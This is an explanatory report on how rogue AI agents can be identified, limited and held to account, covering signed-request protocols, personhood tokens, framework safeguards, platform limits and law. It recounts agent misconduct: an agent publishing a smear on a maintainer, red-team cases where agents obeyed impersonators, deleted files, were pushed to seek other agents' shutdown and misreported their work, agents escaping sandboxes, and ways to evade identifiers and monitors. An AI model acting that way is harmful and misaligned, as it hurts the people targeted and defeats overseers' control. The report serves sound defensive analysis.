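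The closest system already in use is Web Bot Auth, which lets a program sign its requests to websites. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, proposed it in May 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group that October. The group adopted the proposal in September 2026, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026).

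Whoever runs the agent publishes its public key at a fixed location on a website they control. Each request carries that website's address and a signature. The receiving site fetches the key, keeps a copy and uses it to check the signature. This is more reliable than the older methods of recognising a program by the name it gives itself, which any other program can copy, or by its network address, which a cloud company may share among customers or reassign.

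However, anyone who controls a web address can publish a key there without proving who they are. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the September draft of the standard, warns that a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent or whether it is harmless. It adds that nothing stops an agent from abandoning one address and setting up another. An agent with a bad record can therefore escape it by paying for a new web address. The protocol is meant for honest programs that want websites to recognise them. A site can tell when the same program returns and trust it a little more each time.

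The signatures are also limited evidence of what an agent sent, because they have to cover the name of the receiving site but don't have to cover the text. Someone who intercepts a signature that omits the text could attach it to a different message to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and Cloudflare suggests about a minute. A site that wanted to prove which agent had posted a smear would need a signature that covers the post, which the draft allows.

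The draft also doesn't include a way to revoke a stolen key. The owner can take the public key down, but other sites will accept the stolen key until they refresh their copies of the public one. In the draft's sample configuration, a copy lasts 24 hours, which is longer than the typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took to take over the Zero Energy network (about 15 hours).

### Who signs so far

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's service for running agents both sign their requests, Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*. Google calls its own signing experimental, applies it to only some requests, and still advises websites to rely mainly on network addresses. Meta began signing requests from its Muse agent around 12 October 2026 without announcing it, and few requests carried a signature at the end of that month, according to Rijo. Visa and Mastercard have built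 their schemes for AI shopping agents on Web Bot Auth, according to Lohe and Allen in *Securing agentic commerce*.

This list of companies doesn't show how much traffic they sign. Meunier and Major write that most web requests carry no signature. Automated systems made about 58% of requests in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*, but that figure covers every kind of bot, so it doesn't reveal what share of agents sign their requests.

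The companies that sign were already among the easiest to trace. An OpenClaw agent on someone's laptop is harder to trace, and most current work leaves that case for later. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) announced a coalition to develop standards for agents that act on someone's behalf. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports that the proposal mainly covers agents that run on a company's machines and treats local ones like OpenClaw separately. The coalition's members were not public.

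The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also started with the easier cases. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on agents inside organisations, because organisations have more control over these agents and the systems they use. The project would at first exclude external agents from untrusted sources, which include nearly every rogue agent. NIST received more than 600 formal responses and was still planning the project in November, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

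### What if the operator leaves the identifier out?

A malicious operator can decline to use an identifier. Supporters of identifiers reply that websites can refuse unidentified agents or slow them down, so an operator who wants access has to use one. This works only if websites can recognise unidentified agents and their owners want to restrict them.

Recognising an unsigned agent is difficult because people's browsers don't sign requests either. Suppose a website receives 1,000 unsigned requests, 580 from programs and 420 from people, and its detector blocks 90% of the program requests and 5% of the human ones. The site would block 522 requests from programs and 21 from people, and let 58 from programs through. Those 58 would probably include requests from the agents that had tried hardest to look human, so they could cause a disproportionate share of the harm.

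In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) points out that an agent working in a customer's own browser may be indistinguishable from the customer. Loosemore therefore recommends limits on the action itself, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation, which work whether the customer or an agent is acting.

Behaviour over several days can reveal more than a single visit. GitHub could have noticed that MJ Rathbun was active for 59 hours without a break. But an operator who expects such a check can schedule pauses, as the man behind the fake American veteran did after one bad night. At one attack every two hours, pausing for eight hours a day would cut MJ Rathbun's maximum from twelve attacks a day to eight. The operator could make up the difference by running 50% more agents.

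Whether a website wants to refuse unidentified agents depends on its business:

| Service | Can it recognise an unidentified agent? | Does it have a reason to refuse one? |
|---|---|---|
| Interface built for programs | Yes, because every visitor is a program | Yes, and it often requires a key already |
| Online shop | Not if the agent uses the customer's browser | Yes, if it pays for disputed orders, but it also wants sales |
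| Code-hosting or social media site | Sometimes, after days of activity | Partly, because spam is costly but active accounts are valuable |
| Public web page | Often not | Partly, because many sites want search engines and visitors |
| Company network under attack | Only if its defenders notice | Yes, but the attacker doesn't ask for permission |

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that the requirement works best for services that deal only with agents. It helps least against break-ins, because an attacker who logs in with a stolen password looks like an employee.

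Moltbook is an extreme example of a site that gained from open access, because its huge number of registered agents attracted attention. A site with that incentive is unlikely to be the first to require proof of identity, such as a passport. One permissive site can be enough for some kinds of harm, because people can find a smear hosted on a single site if search engines show it.

Honest operators may also have reasons to stay unidentified. Flanagan (2026) observes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that an agent that finds the cheapest product without seeing an advertisement threatens some websites' income. Cloudflare already lets customers block some agents only on pages with advertisements. If labelled agents get worse treatment than agents that pass as people, operators will leave the label off. Websites would need to offer identified agents benefits such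 as faster access or higher limits.

Small operators could also have trouble getting a label that websites accept. Applicants to Cloudflare's approval programme must meet its policies and reach a minimum volume of traffic, according to the blog Agent Community, which criticises this as gatekeeping. A hobbyist with one well-behaved agent might not qualify, and would be blocked along with scammers if websites refused every agent outside the programme.

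Stolen identifiers are another way around a refusal. Attackers already run campaigns on stolen API keys, and a stolen signing key would be similarly useful because it carries someone else's reputation. Tracing the agent would then lead to a victim, as with the copies of OpenClaw installed through Cline. An agent that a stranger has hijacked by prompt injection also has a valid identifier. Reyzelman (2026) writes in *Intent, Not Identity* that the new identity systems will show websites who is visiting but not whether to let them in. A complaint that reaches the victim of a theft is still useful, because the victim can cancel the key or switch off the agent.

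Identifiers would probably help most with careless operators, who might not know about a problem until they receive a complaint. MJ Rathbun's operator let the agent continue after it reported trouble, but might have reacted differently to a message from an issuer that knew the operator's name.

### Proving that a person is involved

Proof-of-personhood credentials show a website that a real person is behind a visit, without revealing who. They could help people whom bot detectors wrongly flag. Mozilla's *PACT* (2026) describes how websites often block people who use a private browsing window or hide their location, or make them solve repeated puzzles.

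Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) is a proposal that Cloudflare announced in June 2026 with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify. A website that knows a user well would give their browser anonymous tokens, which the browser could then redeem at other websites. The design is meant to prevent anyone from using the tokens to track the user. PACT was not yet live at the end of July, according to *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026).

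A token could come from a person at the keyboard or from an agent acting for one, TechSpot reported. The identity company World has released a tool that attaches proof-of-human credentials to agents, according to Claw Times. Such credentials would help against rogue agents mainly by limiting how much one person's agents can do.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each person gets 100 tokens a day and each post on a website uses one. A thousand agents that post every half hour need 48,000 tokens a day, which is the allowance of 480 people. If the operator could buy a person's daily allowance for $1, the tokens would cost $14,400 a month and be the largest expense. The model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, would cost about $6,260 a month.

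But people would sell the tokens. rud.is (2026), a blog critical of PACT, predicts "token farming", in which people collect tokens for others to use. It expects the remedy to be hardware attestation, where the manufacturer vouches for the user's device. Apple has used such a system since 2022. Mozilla credits it with showing that limited batches of anonymous tokens can work, but objects that users have to accept Apple's rules about what software they may run. People with old or unusual devices could be locked out of much of the web.

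Rationing also does little to prevent harm that takes only a few actions. A hundred tokens would be more than enough to publish MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh.

### Revealing the operator only after abuse

An identifier that works everywhere would let websites combine what they know about a person. Flanagan describes someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs only part of that information, but a system that carries a user's identity, intentions and permissions from one service to the next could let somebody piece it all together. People who need anonymity for their safety, such as whistleblowers, would face the greatest risk.

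Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to a particular person. They suggest that it should represent a role or a company, and that an agent meant to stay unidentified should not use the protocol. This protects privacy but removes the link a victim would need to trace an agent to a responsible person. A key can still identify someone who runs a single agent from their own web address, whatever the key is said to represent.

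A pseudonym is a partial solution. In November 2026, Cloudflare introduced a "Hashed User ID", a scrambled code for each person behind a shared agent. A website can use it to block one abusive user without knowing the person's name or blocking the service's other users. If every website received the same code for a user, they could still combine their records about that person. A different code for each site would prevent that, but then one site's warning about a user wouldn't help the others unless the issuer passed it on.

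Other designs allow blocking without any lasting code. In Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, a user spends a token on each request, and the issuer normally refunds it afterwards. If the user misbehaves, the issuer withholds the refund, and the user eventually runs out of tokens. Cloudflare and Google were exploring this to limit how many requests AI agents make. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) presents the broader approach as a way to block abuse without tracking users. These designs could stop an agent, but they wouldn't identify anyone a victim could sue for compensation.

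Cryptography can also reveal a name automatically when somebody breaks a rule. Designs for digital cash from the 1980s exposed anyone who spent the same coin twice. In a simplified version, each token contains a secret number, and a website sends a random challenge whenever the agent uses one:

> answer = identity number + secret number × challenge

Suppose the identity number is 7 and the secret number is 3. A challenge of 2 produces the answer 7 + 3 × 2 = 13, which fits many possible identities. If the agent uses the same token again and gets a challenge of 5, the answer is 7 + 3 × 5 = 22. Anyone with both answers can calculate that the secret number is (22 − 13) ÷ (5 − 2) = 3, so the identity number is 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. A real system would use enormous numbers and make the agent prove that it answered honestly.

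An operator who kept within the limit would stay anonymous, and nobody would have to be trusted with a list of names. But a program can only enforce rules it can check, such as "no more than 100 posts a day", and it can't determine whether a post is defamatory.

For harms that need judgement, someone must have the power to reveal the operator, and that power can be misused. A thief could steal the issuer's list, and a government could demand the names of its critics. Splitting the information between two organisations, so that neither organisation could identify anyone alone, would make both abuses harder but would slow down urgent cases.

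They would then have to agree on what counts as abuse. Some readers took MJ Rathbun's side against Shambaugh, so even that case would have needed a fair hearing. A court or an issuer could keep the operator's name private while ordering the operator to switch the agent off.

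## Can limits be built into agent software and the services agents use?

A court order to switch off an agent is useful only if somebody can carry it out. Limits in the agent's own software can work while the operator is asleep or has lost interest, but the operator can remove them if the software is open source. Code hosts, social platforms, payment firms and server companies also set limits, which the operator can't remove but may be able to avoid by moving the agent elsewhere.

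### Instructions and enforced rules

An operator who doesn't want an agent to publish without permission can write "ask me first" in its instructions or set the framework to hold each post until a person approves it. The model receives the written instruction in the same prompt as web pages and strangers' emails, and may not follow it. Summer Yue's agent, for example, began deleting her email despite a written instruction to confirm first. The framework's rule works whatever the model writes, because the framework runs the tools.

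*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence on this difference. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine and could use email and Discord, a chat service. Four ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The study describes eleven cases, most of them failures, and five attacks that the agents resisted.

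In one case, a researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner. In a channel they had already used, the agent checked the account's permanent ID and refused to obey. In a new private channel, where it had no record of the earlier exchange, the agent accepted the researcher as its owner. It then deleted its memory and persona files on the researcher's orders and gave the researcher administrative access. The agent's prompt named the owner, but the software did not check who was giving the orders.

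In another case, a researcher persuaded an agent to save a link to a shared "constitution", then added rules to the document, including one requiring the agent to try to get other agents shut down. The agent refused about half the time, but the researcher kept rewording the rules until it complied. A safeguard that a stranger can test repeatedly has to hold nearly every time. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in four attempts would be about 94%.

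The models' training did prevent some harm. One agent refused to forge the sender of an email, and another refused to alter stored emails, even though it could have done so through the storage it shared with the email server. But only that refusal protected the emails. If the server had been on a separate machine, the agent could not have edited the files directly even if it had agreed to.

Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures exist, not to measure how often they happen. They gave the agents more freedom than OpenClaw recommends, including unrestricted shell access and direct contact with strangers. The study is weaker evidence about agents that nobody is watching, because people prompted most of the actions and the agents rarely scheduled work for themselves, even when told to act independently.

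### Limits inside the agent

| Limit | Who usually sets it | What it could do for a careless operator | How the operator can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The framework's developers, then the operator | Keep a hijacked agent away from private files and accounts | Change a setting |
| Approval before public or irreversible acts | The framework's developers, then the operator | Hold a post about a named person for review | Turn approval off, or approve without reading |
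| Spending and action caps | The operator, a provider or a card issuer | Stop a runaway agent at a known cost | Raise the cap, if the company allows it |
| Expiry date | The operator or the framework's developers | Stop a forgotten agent | Renew it automatically |
| Tamper-resistant log | The framework's developers, with a copy held elsewhere | Show what the agent did and who told it to | Stop sending the copy |
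| Off switch that the agent can't edit | The operator or a server company | Stop an agent that ignores messages | Restart the agent or move it |

Narrow permissions are easiest to accept when the agent has a narrow job. OpenClaw publishes a cautious configuration that leaves messaging on but blocks shell commands, file access and the creation of other agents. MJ Rathbun's operator could not have used it, because an agent that writes code needs some of those tools. The operator could have allowed only the commands needed for coding, but such lists are hard to maintain. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) found that OpenClaw's rules apply at several levels and that it is complicated to work out which rule takes precedence, so users may misconfigure or weaken them.

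A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do to the operator's own files. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that it can't prevent every harm an agent can do with the access it still has. MJ Rathbun reportedly ran in a sandbox and still reached GitHub. An agent can also escape a sandbox by exploiting a service it can reach from inside. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet this way, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

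Approval works only if the operator reads the requests. Suppose an agent runs every half hour and takes three actions each time. If it asked for approval of every action, the operator would get 144 requests a day, and a careless one would soon approve them all without looking. If it asked only about public posts, payments and deletions, there might be two or three. Even then, an operator who had already told the agent "respond how you want" might have approved the attack on Shambaugh, though they would have had to see it first.

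Some companies now use a second model to reduce the number of approval requests. Anthropic introduced this in its coding agent, Claude Code, as a middle ground between asking for approval of every action and never asking. Anthropic's internal log of mistakes included cases where agents deleted code branches after misreading an instruction and one where an agent tried to change a live database. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar reviewer, which judges only actions that already need approval and can't widen the agent's permissions.

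OpenClaw's version, called auto mode, runs pre-approved commands and sends others to a reviewing model. According to OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*, the reviewer can allow a single low-risk command, and anything uncertain goes to a person. The reviewer receives the command, the folder it will run in and some technical details. That may be enough to recognise a command that wipes a disk. But if the text of a blog post is in a separate file, the command to upload it could look harmless, and the reviewer would need to read the post to catch a smear.

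A spending cap stops only some accidents. When Shapira and colleagues told two agents to reply to each other, the agents kept going for about an hour. A cap on tokens would eventually have ended the exchange. But when a researcher asked an agent to monitor a file, it started two background programs that would run forever without calling the model. These programs used no tokens, so stopping them would take a limit on running time.

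Spending caps are also a poor way to prevent cheap harm, since the text of the attack on Shambaugh would cost a few cents to generate. A cap on public posts is more relevant. A limit of one a day would still let an agent working at MJ Rathbun's pace publish one attack, but not twelve. Paperclip, a program that coordinates many agents, enforces spending caps and keeps an audit trail, according to the UN University Campus Computing Centre. OpenClaw has limits too, but those that *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes apply to each network address or access token that contacts the Gateway, so they protect the agent from a flood of requests but don't protect the people it contacts.

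An expiry date would be most useful against agents that no longer have an operator. If the framework stopped every agent after 30 days unless a person renewed it, an abandoned agent would run for another 15 days on average and 30 at most, however much prepaid credit it had left. Some useful agents would also stop while their owners were on holiday or in hospital.

Operators need logs partly because an agent's own report can be wrong. One of the agents in the study reset its email program to destroy a secret and reported success, but the email was still in the online mailbox. OpenClaw saves transcripts on the operator's disk, where any program with access to the files can read them. A log would be harder to falsify if the framework immediately sent each entry to a separate machine and the agent had no permission to change old entries. Such a log could have settled who wrote the combative lines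 in MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md, but only if the operator had kept it and was willing to hand it over.

An off switch has to work without the model's cooperation. One agent in the study said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but still replied whenever somebody new addressed it. Its software gave it no way to ignore messages. By contrast, an owner who mistakenly thought two agents were stuck in a loop shut one down himself. A stop command sent by chat also needs an identity check, because the stranger who impersonated an owner was able to order a shutdown. An unauthorized shutdown might be welcome if the agent is harassing people, but not if it is monitoring a patient's medication.

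### What changed in the defaults

OpenClaw's developers tightened several defaults during 2026 but kept the most permissive one. By default, an agent can still run commands on the host computer without asking, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*. The developers have called this default "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", meaning they chose it for convenience. When they introduced auto mode, they wrote that they were "not changing the default today" and might consider doing so later.

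They did change what happens when the framework requests approval and nobody answers. In May the framework ran the command by default, but by July it refused by default. This is an improvement for operators who are asleep, though only if they have turned approval requests on.

Other changes protect the operator's computer. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) reports that since about the start of April, commands without a configured location have run in a sandbox if one is available. If none is available, they run on the computer itself. OpenClaw also announced that a March test release began blocking add-ons when a security scan failed or found dangerous code, though users can override the block.

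At least one default became less restrictive. OpenClaw's *Release notes* warn people who share a Gateway that agents with certain tools can now read other agents' conversations, including those of other users, unless someone restricts this access.

Most of OpenClaw's default protections limit who can give an agent orders. The Gateway normally accepts connections only from its own machine, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of passing the message to the agent. The defaults do less to protect strangers from the agent. OpenClaw's *Security* notes that an agent with the messaging tool can, by default, write to people across different chat services.

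Nvidia's NemoClaw, a free security layer for companies that use OpenClaw, is stricter. It blocks every internet address that isn't on an approved list and prompts the operator about each new one, according to Nvidia's *Network Policies*. The policy file sits outside the sandbox, so the agent can't edit it. Blocking unlisted addresses would stop an agent from probing an unrelated website, but it would not have stopped MJ Rathbun, which needed GitHub for its work and published the attack there.

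Security features are not always on, even in products built around them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that IronClaw, a security-focused rewrite of OpenClaw, supports sandboxing only on Linux and leaves it off by default. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, the program shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless the operator has set it to stop instead. Both choices keep the software working on more computers, but a careless operator may not notice that commands are running without a sandbox.

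The latest broad survey, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), covers 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Its findings, taken from public documentation, include the following:

| Feature | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Detailed records of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |

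Four of the agents could act autonomously but had no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, a customer could stop a misbehaving agent only by stopping every other agent too. Developers had published safety tests of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*.

The survey used public information and did not test the products, so some may have safeguards their makers haven't described, and others may have safeguards that don't work. The seven open-source agents it names don't include OpenClaw, and the results predate the changes described above.

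OpenClaw's users have already suggested much of what would help. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study of security discussions on Reddit and GitHub, grouped 543 of their suggestions into seven strategies, including least privilege, isolation, monitoring and human approval. It concluded that developers should build these into the software rather than leave them as advice. Built-in safeguards are especially useful for careless operators, who are the least likely to read advice or change a safe default, but a malicious operator can delete them in minutes.

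### Limits on accounts and posts

Code hosts and social platforms can limit an agent without any help from its operator. A rate limit caps how often an account can do something, such as post or open a pull request. Its effect on an operator with many accounts is easy to calculate:

> maximum actions per day = number of accounts × actions allowed per account

How well a rate limit works depends on how well the platform controls new accounts. Suppose a code host lets each new account open two pull requests a day, and maintainers take ten minutes to review each one. An operator whose thousand agents share one account could send two a day, which would take 20 minutes to review. With 500 accounts, the same agents could send a thousand a day, which would take 167 hours to review.

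The limit of two a day also slows honest newcomers. A student who found the same mistake in ten projects would need five days to report the fixes. Platforms can exempt accounts with a good record, but then the limit affects only new users, including the beginners for whom matplotlib had reserved the task that MJ Rathbun took. The limit also doesn't prevent harm that needs only one post.

Platforms can also cap the number of accounts per person. GitHub's terms have long allowed each person one free account plus a machine account, but this rule is hard to enforce without checking identities. Obstacles at sign-up can enforce it indirectly. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* needed a lot of human help to open email accounts. If each account took five minutes of human time, a thousand would take about 83 hours and cost nearly $1,700 at $20 an hour. The operator would have to pay again to replace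 accounts that the service banned. These obstacles would also make sign-up harder for people who share a phone number or keep a separate account under a pseudonym for their safety.

Puzzles meant to stop bots have mixed results. When one of the study's agents tried to download a research paper, the website showed it a puzzle, as many sites do for visitors from rented servers. Another agent suggested a different address for the same site, and that address worked. The puzzle got in the way of a harmless download, and a harmful agent could probably have avoided it the same way.

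Rules on automated accounts can require a label, a responsible person or prior permission, but many agents are not built to comply. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that 21 of the 30 agents it covered had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI, and six identified themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Agents that act for a user also often ignore robots.txt, a file listing the pages a website wants automated visitors to avoid.

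A labelling rule can still help a platform decide when to act, because it is easier to establish that an account has been active for 59 hours without a break than to judge whether its posts are defamatory. The platform could freeze an unlabelled account for such continuous activity and ask its owner to respond. Some of these accounts would belong to people who use a scheduling tool or to colleagues who share a login, so they would need a quick way to get the account back.

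There is little direct evidence of how well suspensions work. In one of the study's experiments, a researcher impersonating an agent's owner told it to spread a false accusation as widely as possible. Moltbook had temporarily suspended the agent's account for an unrelated reason, so the agent could not post there, but it still emailed the accusation to its whole contact list. Removing software can be even less effective. ARTEX kept spreading after GitHub took it down, although it might have spread further if GitHub had left it up.

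### Payment firms and server companies

A card issuer can enforce a spending cap that the agent can't edit. If an operator gives an agent a prepaid card with $50 on it, the agent can't spend more than that, even if instructions on a malicious web page lead it to try. Payment firms can also ask the cardholder to confirm an unusual purchase, but it is less clear what they should do when the buyer is an agent. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that agents are starting to fill shopping carts and place orders before businesses have agreed on rules for identity, permissions, audit trails and responsibility. A shop may be unable to tell whether a customer approved a purchase, and if it refused every doubtful order, it would lose legitimate sales.

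For fraud, the most useful control may be a delay before the payment firm passes money on to the seller. Suppose a fraudulent agent takes $500 a day from its victims and the first complaint arrives after five days. If the firm pays out daily, $2,500 may be gone by then, but if it holds each payment for a week, it can freeze the full amount. The same hold would keep $3,500 out of reach of an honest new seller with the same income, which could be enough to put a small business under. Firms can shorten the delay for sellers who build up a good record, but a fraudulent agent's operator can also do this if they are patient.

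Server companies can stop the whole agent rather than one of its accounts, and they can do it in stages. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how Anthropic's policy for misuse of its models escalates from slowing a customer's access to suspending it and finally terminating it. A server company could similarly restrict a machine's outgoing traffic, then freeze the machine, and delete it only after an investigation. Freezing preserves the logs and the persona file, which a victim may need to find out what happened.

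A server company that answers complaints within a day would have been too late to stop the typical GPT-6.2 Astra run, which took over the Zero Energy network in about 15 hours. It would do better against a harassment campaign that lasts for weeks, at least until the operator copied the agent's folder to another company's server. It can do nothing about an agent running on a home computer.

Acting faster on complaints means making more mistakes. One server may run an agent alongside a shop's website or a clinic's booking system, and shutting down the server would stop them all. People could also file false complaints to knock a competitor or critic offline. Blocking only the traffic named in the complaint until the customer has had a chance to reply would do less damage. A customer whose server an attacker has taken over might first learn about the agent from the notice.

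## What do laws and bills ask of operators and providers?

A server company that freezes a harmful agent's machine is usually enforcing its own terms of service rather than a law about agents. General law already covers much of the harm an operator can do through an agent, while most new AI laws bind the companies that develop the largest models. The last three columns of the table show whether each measure would affect an agent on an open-weight model, an operator in another country, or an anonymous hobbyist.

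| Measure | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 | Open-weight models | Foreign operators | Anonymous hobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, defamation and computer-misuse law | Operators | In force | Yes | Yes, but hard to enforce | Only once identified |
| California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI | Developers and users of AI | In force since January 2026 | Yes | If a California court can hear the case | Only once identified |
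| Estonia's agent code | People who choose to register | Cabinet approved it; needs parliament | Yes | Only e-residents | No |
| Warner's AI AGENT Act | Large platforms, sellers of agents | Bill, not law | Yes, in registered products | Unclear | Mostly no |
| EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | Model developers | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | At release, but rarely altered copies | Only indirectly | Only indirectly |
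| California's SB 53 | Large model developers | In force since January 2026 | At release | Only indirectly | Only indirectly |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large model developers | Signed; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | At release | Only indirectly | Only indirectly |
| US government's early access to new models | Model developers | Voluntary, with export controls in reserve | Not foreign ones | Can lose access | Can lose access |
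| US customer checks by server companies | Server companies | Proposed in 2024, apparently never finalised | On rented servers | Yes | Not Americans |
| EU Digital Services Act | Hosts and platforms | In force | Yes | Yes | Their posts, not their names |
| China's rules on AI services | Companies serving the Chinese public | In force | Only as a hosted service | No | Yes, through identity checks |
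| Singapore's framework for agents | Nobody; it advises organisations | Published in January 2026 | Yes | No | No |

### Harm the operator did not plan

An agent isn't a legal person, so a victim can't sue it and has to show that somebody behind it is responsible. This is fairly simple if the operator ordered the harm, but harder if the harm was unplanned, because much of the law depends on what the operator intended, knew or should have foreseen.

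To win a negligence case in a common-law country such as the US or the UK, a victim generally has to prove that the operator owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a kind of harm the law compensates. Courts usually ask only whether harm of that general kind was foreseeable. If an agent with broad permissions deletes a stranger's database, the operator would therefore usually need to show more than that nobody could have predicted that particular act. Each publicised incident makes such harm harder to call unforeseeable, and an operator who ignored OpenClaw's security warnings can hardly claim that the risk was unknown.

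The type of harm may be a bigger obstacle. US courts generally don't award negligence damages for financial losses that involve no injury or property damage, so a maintainer who loses a week to a flood of bad code submissions would probably get nothing.

Defamation law can cover posts that the operator never read. Defamation requires a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation and reaches at least one other person. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, a person can publish a statement negligently as well as deliberately. An operator who tells an agent to blog frequently and never checks the blog could well publish its posts negligently in this sense.

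The victim must also prove fault. In the US, a private person usually has to show that the publisher was at least negligent about whether the statement was true. A public figure has to show that the publisher knew it was false or seriously doubted that it was true. An operator who hasn't read a post is unlikely to have done either, so failing to supervise an agent may help the operator when the target is a public figure.

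The invented details that Scott Shambaugh complained about in MJ Rathbun's attack on him might be defamatory, but calling someone prejudiced or insecure is usually opinion, which is not. There is little precedent. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement. The judge relied partly on the fact that the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it, and on OpenAI's warnings that its answers could be wrong, a kind of warning that readers of an agent's blog may not see.

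Computer-misuse law is hardest to apply when an agent does something its user didn't plan. The main US offences cover only people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and the UK's Computer Misuse Act covers only those who know the access is unauthorised. The user who asked an agent for old Canadian divorce records neither intended nor knew about any unauthorised access when the agent started testing websites for security flaws. Someone who learned what the agent was doing and let it continue would be easier to prosecute.

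Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose holding the people and companies that use AI to objective standards of behaviour, so that a victim doesn't have to prove the software had intentions. This makes sense for compensation but is harsher in criminal law, because a hobbyist could get a criminal record for something they neither wanted nor knew about.

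Under AB 316, a California law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause.

### Operators who can't be found or can't pay

A victim in the US can often sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order GitHub, an email service or a payment firm to hand over its records. Courts commonly require some evidence that the claim is sound before they unmask an anonymous speaker. This protects critics from companies that sue only to learn their names, but the victim may have to pay a lawyer before knowing whether the operator is a student or a criminal group overseas.

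The records may also lead only to another victim, such as the owner of a stolen card or a hijacked computer. If the operator is abroad, the person suing may need a foreign court's help both to get the records and to collect any damages. Meanwhile, the deadline to sue for defamation is only one year in England and many US states.

Even an operator whom victims can find may not have enough money to compensate them. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it. In a simple version, an operator compares the cost of a precaution with:

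> expected payment = chance of harm × chance of being found and losing × damages or the operator's assets, whichever is smaller

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $200,000 of harm, and that the operator could prevent this by reviewing its posts, which would take $300 worth of their time a year. The review is worthwhile because it prevents an average of $2,000 of harm a year. But if the operator has only $20,000, and a one in four chance of being found and losing a lawsuit if the harm occurs, they can expect to pay only $50 a year in damages, so skipping the review is cheaper for them.

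Doubling the damages wouldn't change this calculation, because the operator has already run out of money. Even if victims always found the operator and won, the expected payment would rise only to $200, still less than the precaution. Compulsory insurance could solve this problem, since the insurer would pay the victim and might refuse to cover agents without safeguards. Car insurance works roughly this way, but cars have number plates, and the police can stop one that is uninsured. With agents, somebody would have to check the insurance before the agent could do anything.

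### Estonia's agent code

Estonia wants to help online services distinguish an agent from the person it acts for. The Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* describes the original plan, in which people and companies would give agents limited powers instead of access to all their data and services. An agent might only be able to view data or make payments up to a fixed amount.

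*Ministeerium* (Tähismaa, 2026) describes the version the economy ministry presented on 24 September 2026. Registration would be voluntary and open to citizens, legal residents and e-residents (foreigners with an Estonian digital identity). One person could register several agents for different purposes. The agents would have no rights of their own, and their actions would be tied to the person who deployed them.

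That person could, for instance, let an agent pay bills of up to €100 and confirm larger ones personally. A bank could set its own limits or refuse agents entirely. The first planned uses were summarising ten years of someone's blood tests, filing two types of tax return, and paying bills. Estonia hopes to raise the idea with the rest of the EU after testing it.

The 12-day consultation on the draft drew criticism from practitioners, public bodies and lawyers, according to Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026). Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reported that the State Chancellery approved the draft by the deadline but no ministry did. The government narrowed the plan so that, at first, only individuals could register agents, one each. It would assess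 how this worked before going further.

Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of objections. It said the draft was incomplete and contradictory, and could be dangerous if adopted unchanged. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. The agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, both as secure as Estonia's ID card. If people gave broad powers to an agent with weaker protection, an attacker could target the agent instead of the ID card.

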